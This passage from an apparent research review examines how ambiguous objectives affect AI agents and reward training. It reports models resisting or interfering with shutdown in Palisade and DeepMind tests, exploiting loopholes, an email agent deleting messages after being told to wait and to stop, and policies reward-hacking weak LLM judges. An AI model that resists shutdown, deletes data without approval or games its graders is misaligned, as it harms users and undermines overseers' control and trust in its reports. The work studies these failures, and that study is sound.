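| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | More than one, rising with the supply | 49.7 | 49.4 | 73.6 |

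Qwen-2.5-72B appears to exploit loopholes the most in the tax task, but it almost always said that the government wanted the client to pay less. Several models argued that high rates encourage avoidance or reduce economic activity. If a model thinks the government wants the lower tax, choosing it does not go against a known intention, so the choice does not clearly exploit a loophole.

Choi and colleagues describe the card game's intention check as asking what the opponent would prefer, but the question in their printed prompt is how many points the player would want. Even the opponent's preference would not reveal what the writer of the rule meant. Reversing the payoffs showed that incentives affected how some models interpreted the rule, but not that those models knew the intended reading.

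Exploitation was also far from universal. Llama-3.1-70B, which gave away few pencils, scored almost exactly 50 in the card game, while Claude-3.7-Sonnet exploited the card game the most but gave away more than one object. The DeepSeek models, which produce long reasoning before they answer, mostly exploited neither task. A model that exploits one kind of ambiguity may therefore be cooperative with another.

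For the third experiment, Choi and colleagues took 36 stories from the psychologists' work. In one, somebody asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the model has to choose between filling it, adding one sheet and refusing. The person asking may be the worker's boss, equal or subordinate. People's use of loopholes depends on this relationship, but the models' choices followed no consistent pattern. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini-2.0-Flash again chose loopholes more often than many other models.

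In these stories the DeepSeek models also chose loopholes, perhaps because the multiple-choice format listed them as an option. But the models understood the stories poorly. When asked what the other person wanted, the 14-billion-parameter version picked full compliance only 51% of the time and the loophole 40% of the time, while Claude-3.7-Sonnet picked compliance 96% of the time. Many of the 14-billion-parameter model's apparent loophole choices may therefore have been misreadings.

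All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and each answered a single question with no later feedback. The experiments show that models can exploit loopholes and that the kind of ambiguity affects how often they do. They don't measure how often today's agents exploit loopholes, which those agents may also learn to do in training, without being told to keep as many rings as possible.

### The shutdown dispute

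People also disagreed about whether models in a different experiment had misread their instructions or disobeyed them. In tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, some models interfered with a shutdown so that they could finish a set of maths problems. Many people took this for a survival drive, but an interpretability team at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained it better.

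The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The user asked the model to work through a series of problems, and partway through, the model received a message saying that asking for the next one would shut the machine down. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately. They counted even an attempt to submit answers early as non-compliant, so these figures overstate how often the model seriously resisted. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

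| What the team told the model | Immediate compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7 |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84 |
| Complying takes precedence over every other instruction | 100 |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after the shutdown | 100 |

In another version, the model received the shutdown request only after it had submitted its answers, and it complied every time, even without the clarified wording. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of these versions and of the two clarified ones. These results are strong evidence against a survival drive, which should appear when the model faces replacement and should not depend on whether the maths is finished. The clarified wording could still fail, since zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%,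 and the team said that resistance might reappear in a different environment.

Ambiguity is a convincing explanation where the model had no warning. The user had asked it to complete all the problems, then a message arrived that made this impossible. Nothing indicated which mattered more, so in requirements terms the objective was underspecified about priority. The clarified wording also removed a more ordinary misunderstanding. The model had sometimes stopped responding, apparently because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown, so the team added an instruction to keep asking for problems. This addition was sensible, but it meant that the rewording changed two things at once.

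Critics objected that in the runs where the model was warned, the wording was already clear. They argued that a student who knows they must hand over their exam paper if the invigilator asks has no excuse for hiding it. The team replied that the model may not have taken the situation at face value. The problems were trivially easy and the shutdown was sudden and dramatic, like an announcement in an escape room, where players might assume that getting round it is part of the game. In 89% of the non-compliant runs with a warning, the model's reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

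On this account, the agent took the order for a puzzle, so it misread the situation rather than the sentence. This is plausible for some runs but less reassuring as a defence, since an agent that treats surprising orders as puzzles could also do so outside a test. Palisade's researchers also reported that harder maths problems made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the easy ones revealed the test.

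In their reply, Palisade's researchers agreed with more of the DeepMind analysis than many readers had noticed. They had never claimed that the models had a survival drive, and they also thought the models resisted shutdown mainly to complete the task. But in their own tests, some models still resisted when told that allowing shutdown took precedence over everything else. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts and found that they worked less well than its own, which it took as further evidence that behaviour is sensitive to wording.

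Palisade's full paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown affected behaviour, as the ambiguity account predicts. But some models interfered even when explicitly told not to, and the highest rate observed was 97% of trials. It is hard to think of a plausible reading of "do not interfere" that allows interfering, so those trials look like disobedience.

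Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Ambiguous wording can't explain this difference. Position may affect how much priority a model gives an instruction, but developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more authority than the user's message.

A further objection is that rewording an instruction can stop unwanted behaviour even if ambiguity didn't cause it. Being stopped gets in the way of nearly any task, so an agent that pursues tasks hard has a reason to avoid being stopped. An explicit order of priority may outweigh that reason without removing it. On this view, the DeepMind result shows that the new wording worked, but not that ambiguity in the old wording caused the behaviour. One side of the exchange was fairly relaxed about this, because people can write priorities into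 the prompt if models reliably follow them. The other thought it hopeless to write a separate priority for every unwanted action that might help with a task.

Newer models still resist shutdown, but much less often. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tested seven models with explicit shutdown instructions and gave them a way to check that the request was genuine. In a setting based on replayed sessions, the Qwen model failed to comply in 6.1% of cases, Kimi in 1.8% and DeepSeek in 1.7%, while the other four always complied. Models failed to comply in 2.7% of cases when asked directly to stop, compared with 0.3% when the message cancelled the task. This difference fits the task-completion account, because an agent whose task is cancelled has nothing left to finish, although the rate was nearly as low (0.4%) when a manager intervened.

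Most non-compliant agents in the study's two benchmark settings issued the next command for the task without refusing or asking to wait, so it is hard to tell whether they had decided against the instruction or given it too little weight to affect their next action. Both count as disobedience by the definition above, since the wording was clear, but only an agent that has weighed the instruction and rejected it is pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's.

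### Deleted emails and missing files

Investigators outside the laboratory usually have one run, an incomplete record and no chance to try another wording. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of AI misconduct from public sources, considers a coding agent that deletes files without being asked. The agent might be pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's, or it might have misunderstood the instructions or failed to recall them. The study's classifier treats unclear cases as ordinary errors. This default is reasonable for now, but it will become less so as models get better at understanding what people ask of them.

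The best-known case of 2026 involves Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She had connected her email to an agent built with OpenClaw, a program that runs on the user's own computer. By her account, which Willison reproduces on his weblog, she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting emails anyway. Over about three minutes she sent messages including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued, with a note to itself to "keep looping until we clear everything old". Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that she eventually ran to the computer to stop it.

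Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. Either way, the original instruction, "Don't action until I tell you to", has no plausible reading that permits deletion before approval, so the agent neither misread an ambiguous instruction nor exploited a loophole.

Yue thought that the agent had lost the instruction during compaction. When a conversation grows too long for a model to take in at once, the software may compress the earlier part, and a clearly worded instruction can be lost as easily as a vague one. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this. The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, where bad wording should also have caused trouble, so the difference in size is a much more likely cause.

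She was not certain of the full explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when another user suggested the agent might have had instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. A leftover instruction to be proactive would have conflicted with the rule about waiting, and once that rule was gone, it could have made the agent more likely to act.

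If the model no longer had the rule, deleting the first emails was not disobedience either. If the user's later messages reached the model while it was working, it disobeyed very clear instructions by carrying on. If the software held those messages back until the model had finished a step, the fault lay in how it delivered them. In either case, the remedy is a safeguard that does not depend on the model's memory of the conversation, such as a mail program that blocks every deletion until the user approves it.

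William Baude, a law professor, also lost files in 2026, to an agent working on a page-renumbering task. The request did not mention deletion, and no sense of "renumber" includes it, but this does not establish what went wrong. If the agent made renumbered copies and then deleted the originals as leftovers, it misjudged an unstated limit on what it was allowed to do, and a sentence such as "keep the original files" might have prevented the loss. If it overwrote or removed them through a faulty command, it had understood the request but carried it out badly, and no rewording of the request would have corrected the command.

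## How a language model turns an ambiguous objective into a reward

An agent can also pick up an unintended reading during training. Suppose a developer trains an agent on the folder request, and means "that nobody uses" to apply to the reports as well as the logs. Four steps lead from the request to a change in the policy, and any of the first three can determine how the request is interpreted, correctly or incorrectly.

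### From the sentence to criteria

A person or a language model first breaks the objective into a rubric, for example:

- Deleted the old reports and logs that nobody uses, and no other files (weight 5)
- Told the user when the folder was clean (weight 2)
- Deleted a file that somebody opened this month (weight −3)

A negative weight marks something the agent should avoid. The first criterion copies the ambiguous phrase, so the judge has to choose how to read it. If the criterion had said "deleted every old report" instead, the rubric's writer would have resolved the ambiguity incorrectly.

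The developer can catch such a mistake by reading the rubric, but there may be too many rubrics to read. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts for training, each with its own rubric. The people who later use the agent normally don't see the rubrics.

Developers who train on general principles skip this step. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes constitutional AI, in which a model compares two responses against a randomly chosen principle, such as being "less risky for humanity in the long run". The model therefore interprets the developer's own wording.

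### From criteria to verdicts

For each criterion, the judge reads the record of the run and returns 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. It cannot report that the answer depends on what the criterion means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that a model applying open terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" has to choose one interpretation of them. The output may not show which one it chose. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the judge gave a yes or no and a confidence score, but no explanation.

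Graders can agree on what an answer contains and still score it differently. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) examines Thai bar exam essays that raised a point the grading regulations do not address. Three human examiners and three language models agreed on which citation a candidate had omitted. In all three contested cases, one examiner graded strictly, the other two graded leniently, and the models' grades fell in between. Reading the essays more carefully would not have resolved the disagreement, which was about what the rubric required.

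In the folder example, a judge that applies "that nobody uses" only to the logs returns 1 on the first criterion for a run that deleted the accountant's report. The developer will discover this only by checking that run.

### From verdicts to a number

A fixed formula then combines the verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues write w_k for the weight of criterion k and g_k for its verdict:

R = [sum of w_k × g_k over positive weights + sum of |w_k| × (1 − g_k) over negative weights] / sum of all |w_k|

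For each criterion with a positive weight, a run earns that weight if it meets the criterion. For each criterion with a negative weight, it earns the weight's absolute value if it avoids what the criterion describes. Dividing the run's score by the maximum possible score keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Two runs could both send the message and treat every other file correctly, but differ in how they treat the accountant's report. The absolute values of the weights sum to 10.

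| | Judge applies "that nobody uses" to reports and logs | Judge applies it only to logs |
|---|---|---|
| Run that keeps the report | (5 + 2 + 3) / 10 = 1.0 | (0 + 2 + 3) / 10 = 0.5 |
| Run that deletes the report | (0 + 2 + 0) / 10 = 0.2 | (5 + 2 + 0) / 10 = 0.7 |

How the judge reads one phrase determines which run scores higher, even though the third criterion explicitly penalises the deletion. Under the unintended reading, the first and third criteria conflict, so no run in this folder can score above 0.7. A developer who noticed that limit might trace it to the wording, but an average over thousands of folders would probably hide it.

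Weights also determine how much of one criterion is worth giving up for another. If the rubric has no weights, the judge has to supply that trade-off. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to campus. The first names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the second recommends one option in at most 12 words. One set of weights gives the first answer 0.70 and the second 0.30, and another set reverses the scores. Both sets are compatible with the rubric, so it does not determine which answer is better.

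Judges often name a winner even when the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact criterion scores for 1,345 pairs in which each answer was better in some respect, and told them to withhold a verdict in such cases. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the model. Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. However, when GPT-6.1-sol had to read the answers instead of receiving scores, and the rubric didn't say how to weigh the criteria, it named a winner without stating the weighting it relied on in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Better reasoning helps a judge follow a stated rule about trade-offs, but it cannot recover the intended trade-offs when the rubric omits them.

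### From a number to a policy update

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, give the calculation, here without a small constant that prevents division by zero:

advantage of a run = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

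Training makes runs with positive advantages more likely and runs with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose two of four runs keep the accountant's report and two delete it. If the judge applies "that nobody uses" only to the logs, each run that keeps the report gets a reward of 0.5 and each run that deletes it gets 0.7. Subtracting the mean (0.6) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.1) gives the deletions an advantage of +1 and the other runs −1. Under the intended reading, the rewards are 1.0 for keeping the report and 0.2 for deleting it, and the advantages are reversed. The misreading pushes the policy as hard as the intended reading would, even though it separates the rewards by only 0.2 instead of 0.8. Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation, which would weaken the misreading's push.

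Nothing at this step interprets language, so nothing can correct an earlier misreading. The user sees only the finished agent, which deletes old reports.

### How reliable the judge has to be

The judge in the table used one reading throughout. Suppose instead that it applies the intended reading with probability p and a looser one otherwise, and that a run earns 1 if it meets the reading applied to it and 0 if it does not. The policy can behave in two ways. Careful behaviour, such as checking who opens each file, meets only the intended reading and succeeds 60% of the time. Easy behaviour, such as deleting by date, always meets the looser reading and never the intended one. The expected rewards are:

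- careful behaviour: 0.6 × p
- easy behaviour: 1 − p

Let p be the probability that the judge applies the intended reading. The easy behaviour, deleting by date, earns 1 − p on average, and careful work earns 0.6p, so training favours deleting by date when p is below 1/1.6, or 0.625. For example, if the judge applies the intended reading 60% of the time, deleting by date earns 0.40 on average and careful work earns 0.36.

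If careful behaviour succeeds with probability s, it earns more reward on average than the easy behaviour only when the judge applies the intended reading in more than 1/(1 + s) of cases. Early in training, s might be only 10%, which would put this threshold at about 91%. The policy could then settle on the easy behaviour before training had made the careful one reliable enough to earn more reward.

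The threshold is lower if careful work also satisfies the looser reading. Careful behaviour then earns 0.6 whichever reading the judge applies, and easy behaviour earns more only if p is below 0.4. A loose reading that only asks for less is therefore less dangerous than one that conflicts with the intended reading, as in the example of the accountant's report.

### Varying judges and consistently wrong ones

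Two judges with the same p can reward different behaviour. A judge with a p of 0.7 might switch readings from run to run, in which case careful behaviour would earn more on average in every folder, 0.42 against 0.30. Another might apply the intended reading to every run in 70% of folders and the looser one to every run in the rest. If the policy can tell these folders apart, it can learn to delete by date wherever that earns more reward. If a judge always takes the wrong reading, p is 0, careful work earns nothing, and more training only makes the policy better at the wrong task.

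Gupta and Joshi give a formula for errors that are purely random. If a judge wrongly accepts a share a of bad runs and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones, and r is the reward a run deserves (0 or 1), then

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r

Good runs keep their lead as long as a and b add up to less than 1, although a smaller lead slows learning. In one study in the survey, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of maths questions scored 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

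With random errors, the two behaviours above would break even at p = 0.5, because failed attempts at careful work would sometimes earn a reward too. The actual threshold is higher because only one kind of failure earns a reward under the looser reading, and the policy can produce that kind reliably.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by corrupting a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker systematically accepted answers that were merely close, the policy learned to give such answers, and its accuracy levelled off below what correct rewards achieved. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy began writing code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi report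 that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The policies were small and the errors artificial, but a checker that treats "close" as "correct" is very much like a judge that interprets a criterion loosely.

A language-model judge seems more likely to keep to one reading of an ambiguous objective than to switch readings at random. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another. In *SpecEval* (2025), which scored models against their developers' published guidelines, Gemini 2.0 Flash was lenient towards nearly every model and GPT-4.1 tended to be strict. If one judge supplies all the rewards, the policy will probably learn that judge's readings rather than an average of what different judges would accept.

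### Measuring disagreement between judges

He and colleagues measured how much language models disagree when they judge replies by the same rules. They reworded 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude as requirements, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." Five open-weight models then judged whether replies in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, complied. The models applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations and the five most contested rules to 5,000.

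The measure of disagreement was Shannon entropy. If a share q of the judges answers yes, then

entropy = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

With five judges, the entropy of their verdicts is 0 when all agree, 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when they split three to two. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The most contested rule requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and the judges disagreed on it in 94% of conversations.

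Much of this disagreement is probably about whether a rule applies at all. For example, if a reply corrects a spreadsheet formula without mentioning equality, one judge could fail it for not recognising the right to equality, and another could pass it because it denies nobody's rights. He et al. point out that constitutional methods do not explicitly check whether a rule applies. A judge's plain mistakes also count as disagreement when it is measured by entropy. And the original principles are used to choose the better of two responses, so the figures for pass-or-fail rules may not carry over to them.

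Stronger judges given a much more detailed text still disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro OpenAI's full model specification, a long document on how its models should behave. Each pair of judges agreed on about 70% of responses, and the agreement score for all three was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the principles. The researchers designed the test requests to set one value against another, so judges would presumably disagree less on ordinary requests.

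How the verdicts were combined also mattered a great deal. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most from one another, all five models' responses failed 9.7% of the time when it took a majority of judges to fail a response, and 49.4% of the time when it took only one.

### The default towards broad readings

Judges also have their own tendency when nobody tells them how to interpret a rule. He and colleagues asked for each verdict without guidance, then with an instruction to read the rule narrowly, and then with an instruction to read it broadly. A narrow reading keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, while a broad reading serves the rule's purpose, even if that means departing from the literal text. Where the narrow and broad verdicts differed, they checked which one the unguided verdict matched.

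On average, all five judges leaned towards broad readings, especially of a rule about minimising existential risks. Most judges read a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions more narrowly. A developer who gives no guidance therefore still gets a particular style of interpretation, which can vary between rules.

A broad reading of an objective can still be strict. In the folder case, it would favour keeping the accountant's report, because the purpose is presumably to clear out what nobody needs. But a judge can read a purpose too broadly. He et al. reproduce a conversation in which GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting a human come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a virus lockdown, GPT-4 kept a couple shut in the lift for their own safety and still would not open the doors after sixteen imagined hours.

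### Instructions on how to interpret a rule

The first remedy that He and colleagues tested was to leave the rule unchanged and tell every judge to interpret it in the same way. They adapted twelve instructions from the principles that American courts use to interpret statutes. Under "negative implication", for example, a judge treats a list as complete, so anything missing from it falls outside the rule. Under "surplus meaning", a judge assumes that every word adds something, and under "harmonisation", a judge looks for a reading in which the parts of a rule do not conflict. The table gives average entropy across the five judges.

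| Rule (shortened) | No instruction | Most effective instruction | Least effective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| Desire solely humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three instructions tied) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
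| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad, harmonisation) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonisation) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

Instructions usually reduced disagreement, but a lot remained even with the most effective ones. No instruction worked best for every rule. Negative implication reduced disagreement the most for the rule on equality and the least for the rule on assumptions about the user, so a developer would have to test instructions on each rule separately.

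An instruction can also make judges disagree where they had agreed before. He et al. therefore compared the average fall in entropy in contested conversations with the average rise in conversations where the judges had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, all twelve instructions lowered the overall average, but only the surplus meaning instruction produced an average fall larger than its average rise. Both results can hold because the judges had agreed on that rule in only about 14% of conversations, so new disagreements in those conversations hardly affect the overall average.

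### Rewriting the rule

The second remedy changes the text of the rules. He et al. had a small language model propose new wordings for five rules and used a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, to judge each wording under the twelve instructions, which stood in for twelve different readers. In one method, the small model rewrote a rule repeatedly and the researchers kept the version with the lowest entropy. In the other, they trained the small model with a reward that gave 80% weight to agreement and 20% to staying close to the original text. The table shows the best revisions that most human reviewers thought kept the original meaning.

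| Original rule (shortened) | Revised rule (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
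| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition, which probably explains much of their success. A reply about a spreadsheet now clearly complies, since it does not promote torture. But the revisions also change what the rules require. A neutral history of the slave trade might satisfy the revised first rule but fail the original, which also mentions slavery and requires the reply to oppose it.

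Seven people checked the revisions for substantial changes in meaning. The repeated rewriting failed on four of the five rules. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges could easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but that was not the rule's purpose. The trained version that handled all five rules together passed on every one.

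He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee that a rule matches its writer's intent. For example, the folder criterion could be rewritten as "deleted every report and log that is both old and unused" or as "deleted all old reports, and any old logs that nobody uses". Either version would remove the grammatical ambiguity and could bring entropy close to zero, but only the developer knows that the first is correct. The experiments also measured verdicts rather than the behaviour of a policy trained on the new rules, and they used one model following twelve instructions, which is a weaker test than twelve independent judges.

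Even separate judges may not be very independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as between models in Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was 0.07.

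*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, on all seven sets of graded criteria it examined, judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, although unreliable labels could also produce that pattern. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a criterion is clear.

### When the language model writes reward code

When the reward is code, the language model interprets the objective earlier, as it writes the program. A misreading then affects every run, but a developer can inspect the code for it. For example, if a line awards a point for each deleted report over a year old, the developer can see that the reward does not depend on whether anyone uses the report. The agent's later users are unlikely to see the code.

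Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied this mostly in simple grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that gave extra rewards for progress. The researchers examined 49 of the programs that had gone through revision and named a main fault for each:

- In 23 programs, small repeated rewards drowned out the reward for finishing. One program paid 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and finished only about 5% of the time.
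- In 17 programs, the language model had misunderstood the task's terms. It used the wrong number for an action, for instance, or relied on a data field that did not exist.
- The other 9 had rarer or mixed faults.

The misunderstandings in the second group are errors rather than ambiguity, since each action number has one correct meaning, but they show how much can depend on a single interpretation. In a task with a key and a locked door, agents trained on code from a single attempt succeeded 58.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points across ten attempts. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on five of these programs, with five random starting points each, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. That estimate is rough, with an interval from 66% to 100%, and in a harder task the share was only about half.

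Revising the code after short trial runs raised success on the locked-door task to 97.6%. The revisions relied on a measure of success that did not come from the generated code: whether the agent had reached the goal. A developer has no such measure for a clean folder. A language model could instead judge whether the resulting behaviour matches the description, as in CARD, a system that Su and colleagues describe. The same misreading could then go unnoticed, though, as with DeepSeek's combined policy and judge.

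Examples of the wanted behaviour provide evidence that does not depend on the wording. *Masked IRL* (2025) treats language alone as an unreliable guide to what a person wants, and learns a robot's reward from commands paired with demonstrations. A developer could likewise supply a folder they had tidied by hand. If they removed last year's unused reports but kept the accountant's report, the demonstration fits the intended reading and rules out the reading that every old report should be removed.

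## Which kinds of ambiguity survive into the reward

An ambiguous objective does not always produce a badly trained agent. An ambiguity survives into the reward if it leads the trained policy to follow a reading the user did not intend. That requires three conditions:

1. Writing the criteria does not remove the ambiguity in favour of the intended reading.
2. The judge does not settle it as the user would.
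3. The policy can reach the cheaper reading. In training, it comes across behaviour that satisfies an unintended reading with less work, and that behaviour earns more.

In the folder example, a developer can keep the first condition from holding by writing "deleted only files that are both old and unused". *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a routine for this, in which rubric writers read several model responses and restate in their own words what the user wants and why before they write any criteria. If they took "improve my Spanish" at face value, they might reward lists of beginner vocabulary. If they miss an ambiguity, a judge that sees the access records may still choose the intended reading. If nobody has opened the old reports in the training folders, deleting them by date earns no extra reward.

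Rubric writers can also resolve an ambiguity the wrong way. They usually try to make each criterion test one thing, so one might split "old reports and logs that nobody uses" into "deleted the old reports" and "deleted the logs that nobody uses". This applies "that nobody uses" only to the logs, perhaps without the writer noticing that there was a choice. Both criteria are clear, but even a judge that applies them perfectly will reward deleting an old report that the accountant still uses.

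### A weak judge and a strong one

The most detailed evidence on the second condition comes from Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, who trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same criteria, but training did not use its verdicts. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

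Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just started to credit and calculated how many of these credits the panel rejected:

wrong share = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

Under the weak judge, the wrong share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, the researchers repeated the weak-judge run with policies two and four times as large, and the share again rose by about 25 points.

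Part of this rise could have happened without exploitation, because as a policy runs out of real improvements, mistakes form a larger share of the new credits even if their number stays the same. But other results suggest that the policy was exploiting the weak judge. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its gains by the end, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of them.

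The weak judge was only slightly less accurate than the panel models on ordinary answers. When the researchers compared verdicts with medical experts' labels, the weak judge scored 76.3 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally, and the panel models scored about 80 to 81. Training reinforces whatever answers the judge wrongly credits, so even a small difference in average accuracy can matter a great deal. The scores also show that the panel is an imperfect reference.

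### How judges gave undeserved credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences. The researchers describe three failure types, each with two forms:

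| Failure type | Form | Share of cases (%) | What the judge accepted | Nearest kind of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | Missed conjunct | 32.9 | One part of a criterion that required several | Syntactic |
| Partial compound | Incomplete list | About 3 | Fewer items than the criterion required | None |
| Implicit as explicit | Inferred content | 17.9 | A claim that the answer never stated | Pragmatic |
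| Implicit as explicit | Missing support | 16.6 | A claim without the required reason or qualification | None |
| Imprecise verification | Substituted concept | About 8 | A related but different concept | Lexical |
| Imprecise verification | Topic match | 21.1 | An answer on the right topic without the specific claim | None |

The weak judge produced about seven times as many of these cases as the strong one, but the mix hardly varied between judges, subjects or stages of training.

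The last column is an inference from the descriptions, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not classify the cases by ambiguity. A judge that misreads a clear criterion has made an error that rewording the objective might not have prevented. For example, if a criterion requires the name of a drug and its dose, a judge that credits an answer with only the name has made an error, because no plausible reading of "and" makes the name enough. The grading instructions also required every judge to credit a criterion only if the answer met all its parts, so most cases in which a judge overlooked a missing part were probably errors.

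The same instructions settled one ambiguity by telling judges that an answer does not have to mention every example a criterion introduces with "such as", "for example" or "including". They would not settle the syntactic ambiguity in a criterion like "lists side effects and symptoms that need urgent care", where the judge would have to decide whether "that need urgent care" also applies to the side effects.

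Substituted concepts also look mostly like errors. Accepting "heart attack" where the criterion requires "heart failure" confuses two distinct conditions. The criterion "Explains how to treat shock" would be lexically ambiguous, because "shock" can mean a dangerous failure of circulation or a state of distress, though a medical question would usually make the meaning clear.

Inferred content is the form most likely to include real ambiguity. Suppose the criterion is "tells the patient not to drive", and the answer says that untreated seizures make driving dangerous. Most patients would take this as advice not to drive, an example of what Grice called implicature. The grading instructions did not specify whether implied advice counts. A judge that credits the answer may be using a sensible reading of "tells" that the panel did not share.

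The method makes real ambiguity hard to detect. The researchers counted a case only if all three panel models rejected the credit, so criteria that divided the panel, where ambiguity seems most likely, were excluded. In the prompt for the one-sentence explanations, they also stated that the judge had been "fooled" and asked which requirement it had failed to enforce, which left little room to explain that the criterion had two readings. The panel could also be wrong. *PReMISE* (2026), a study of how rubrics change a judge's scoring, warns that judges can agree on a flawed interpretation.

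### Requirements missing from the rubric

A better judge cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the same model before training. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without them.

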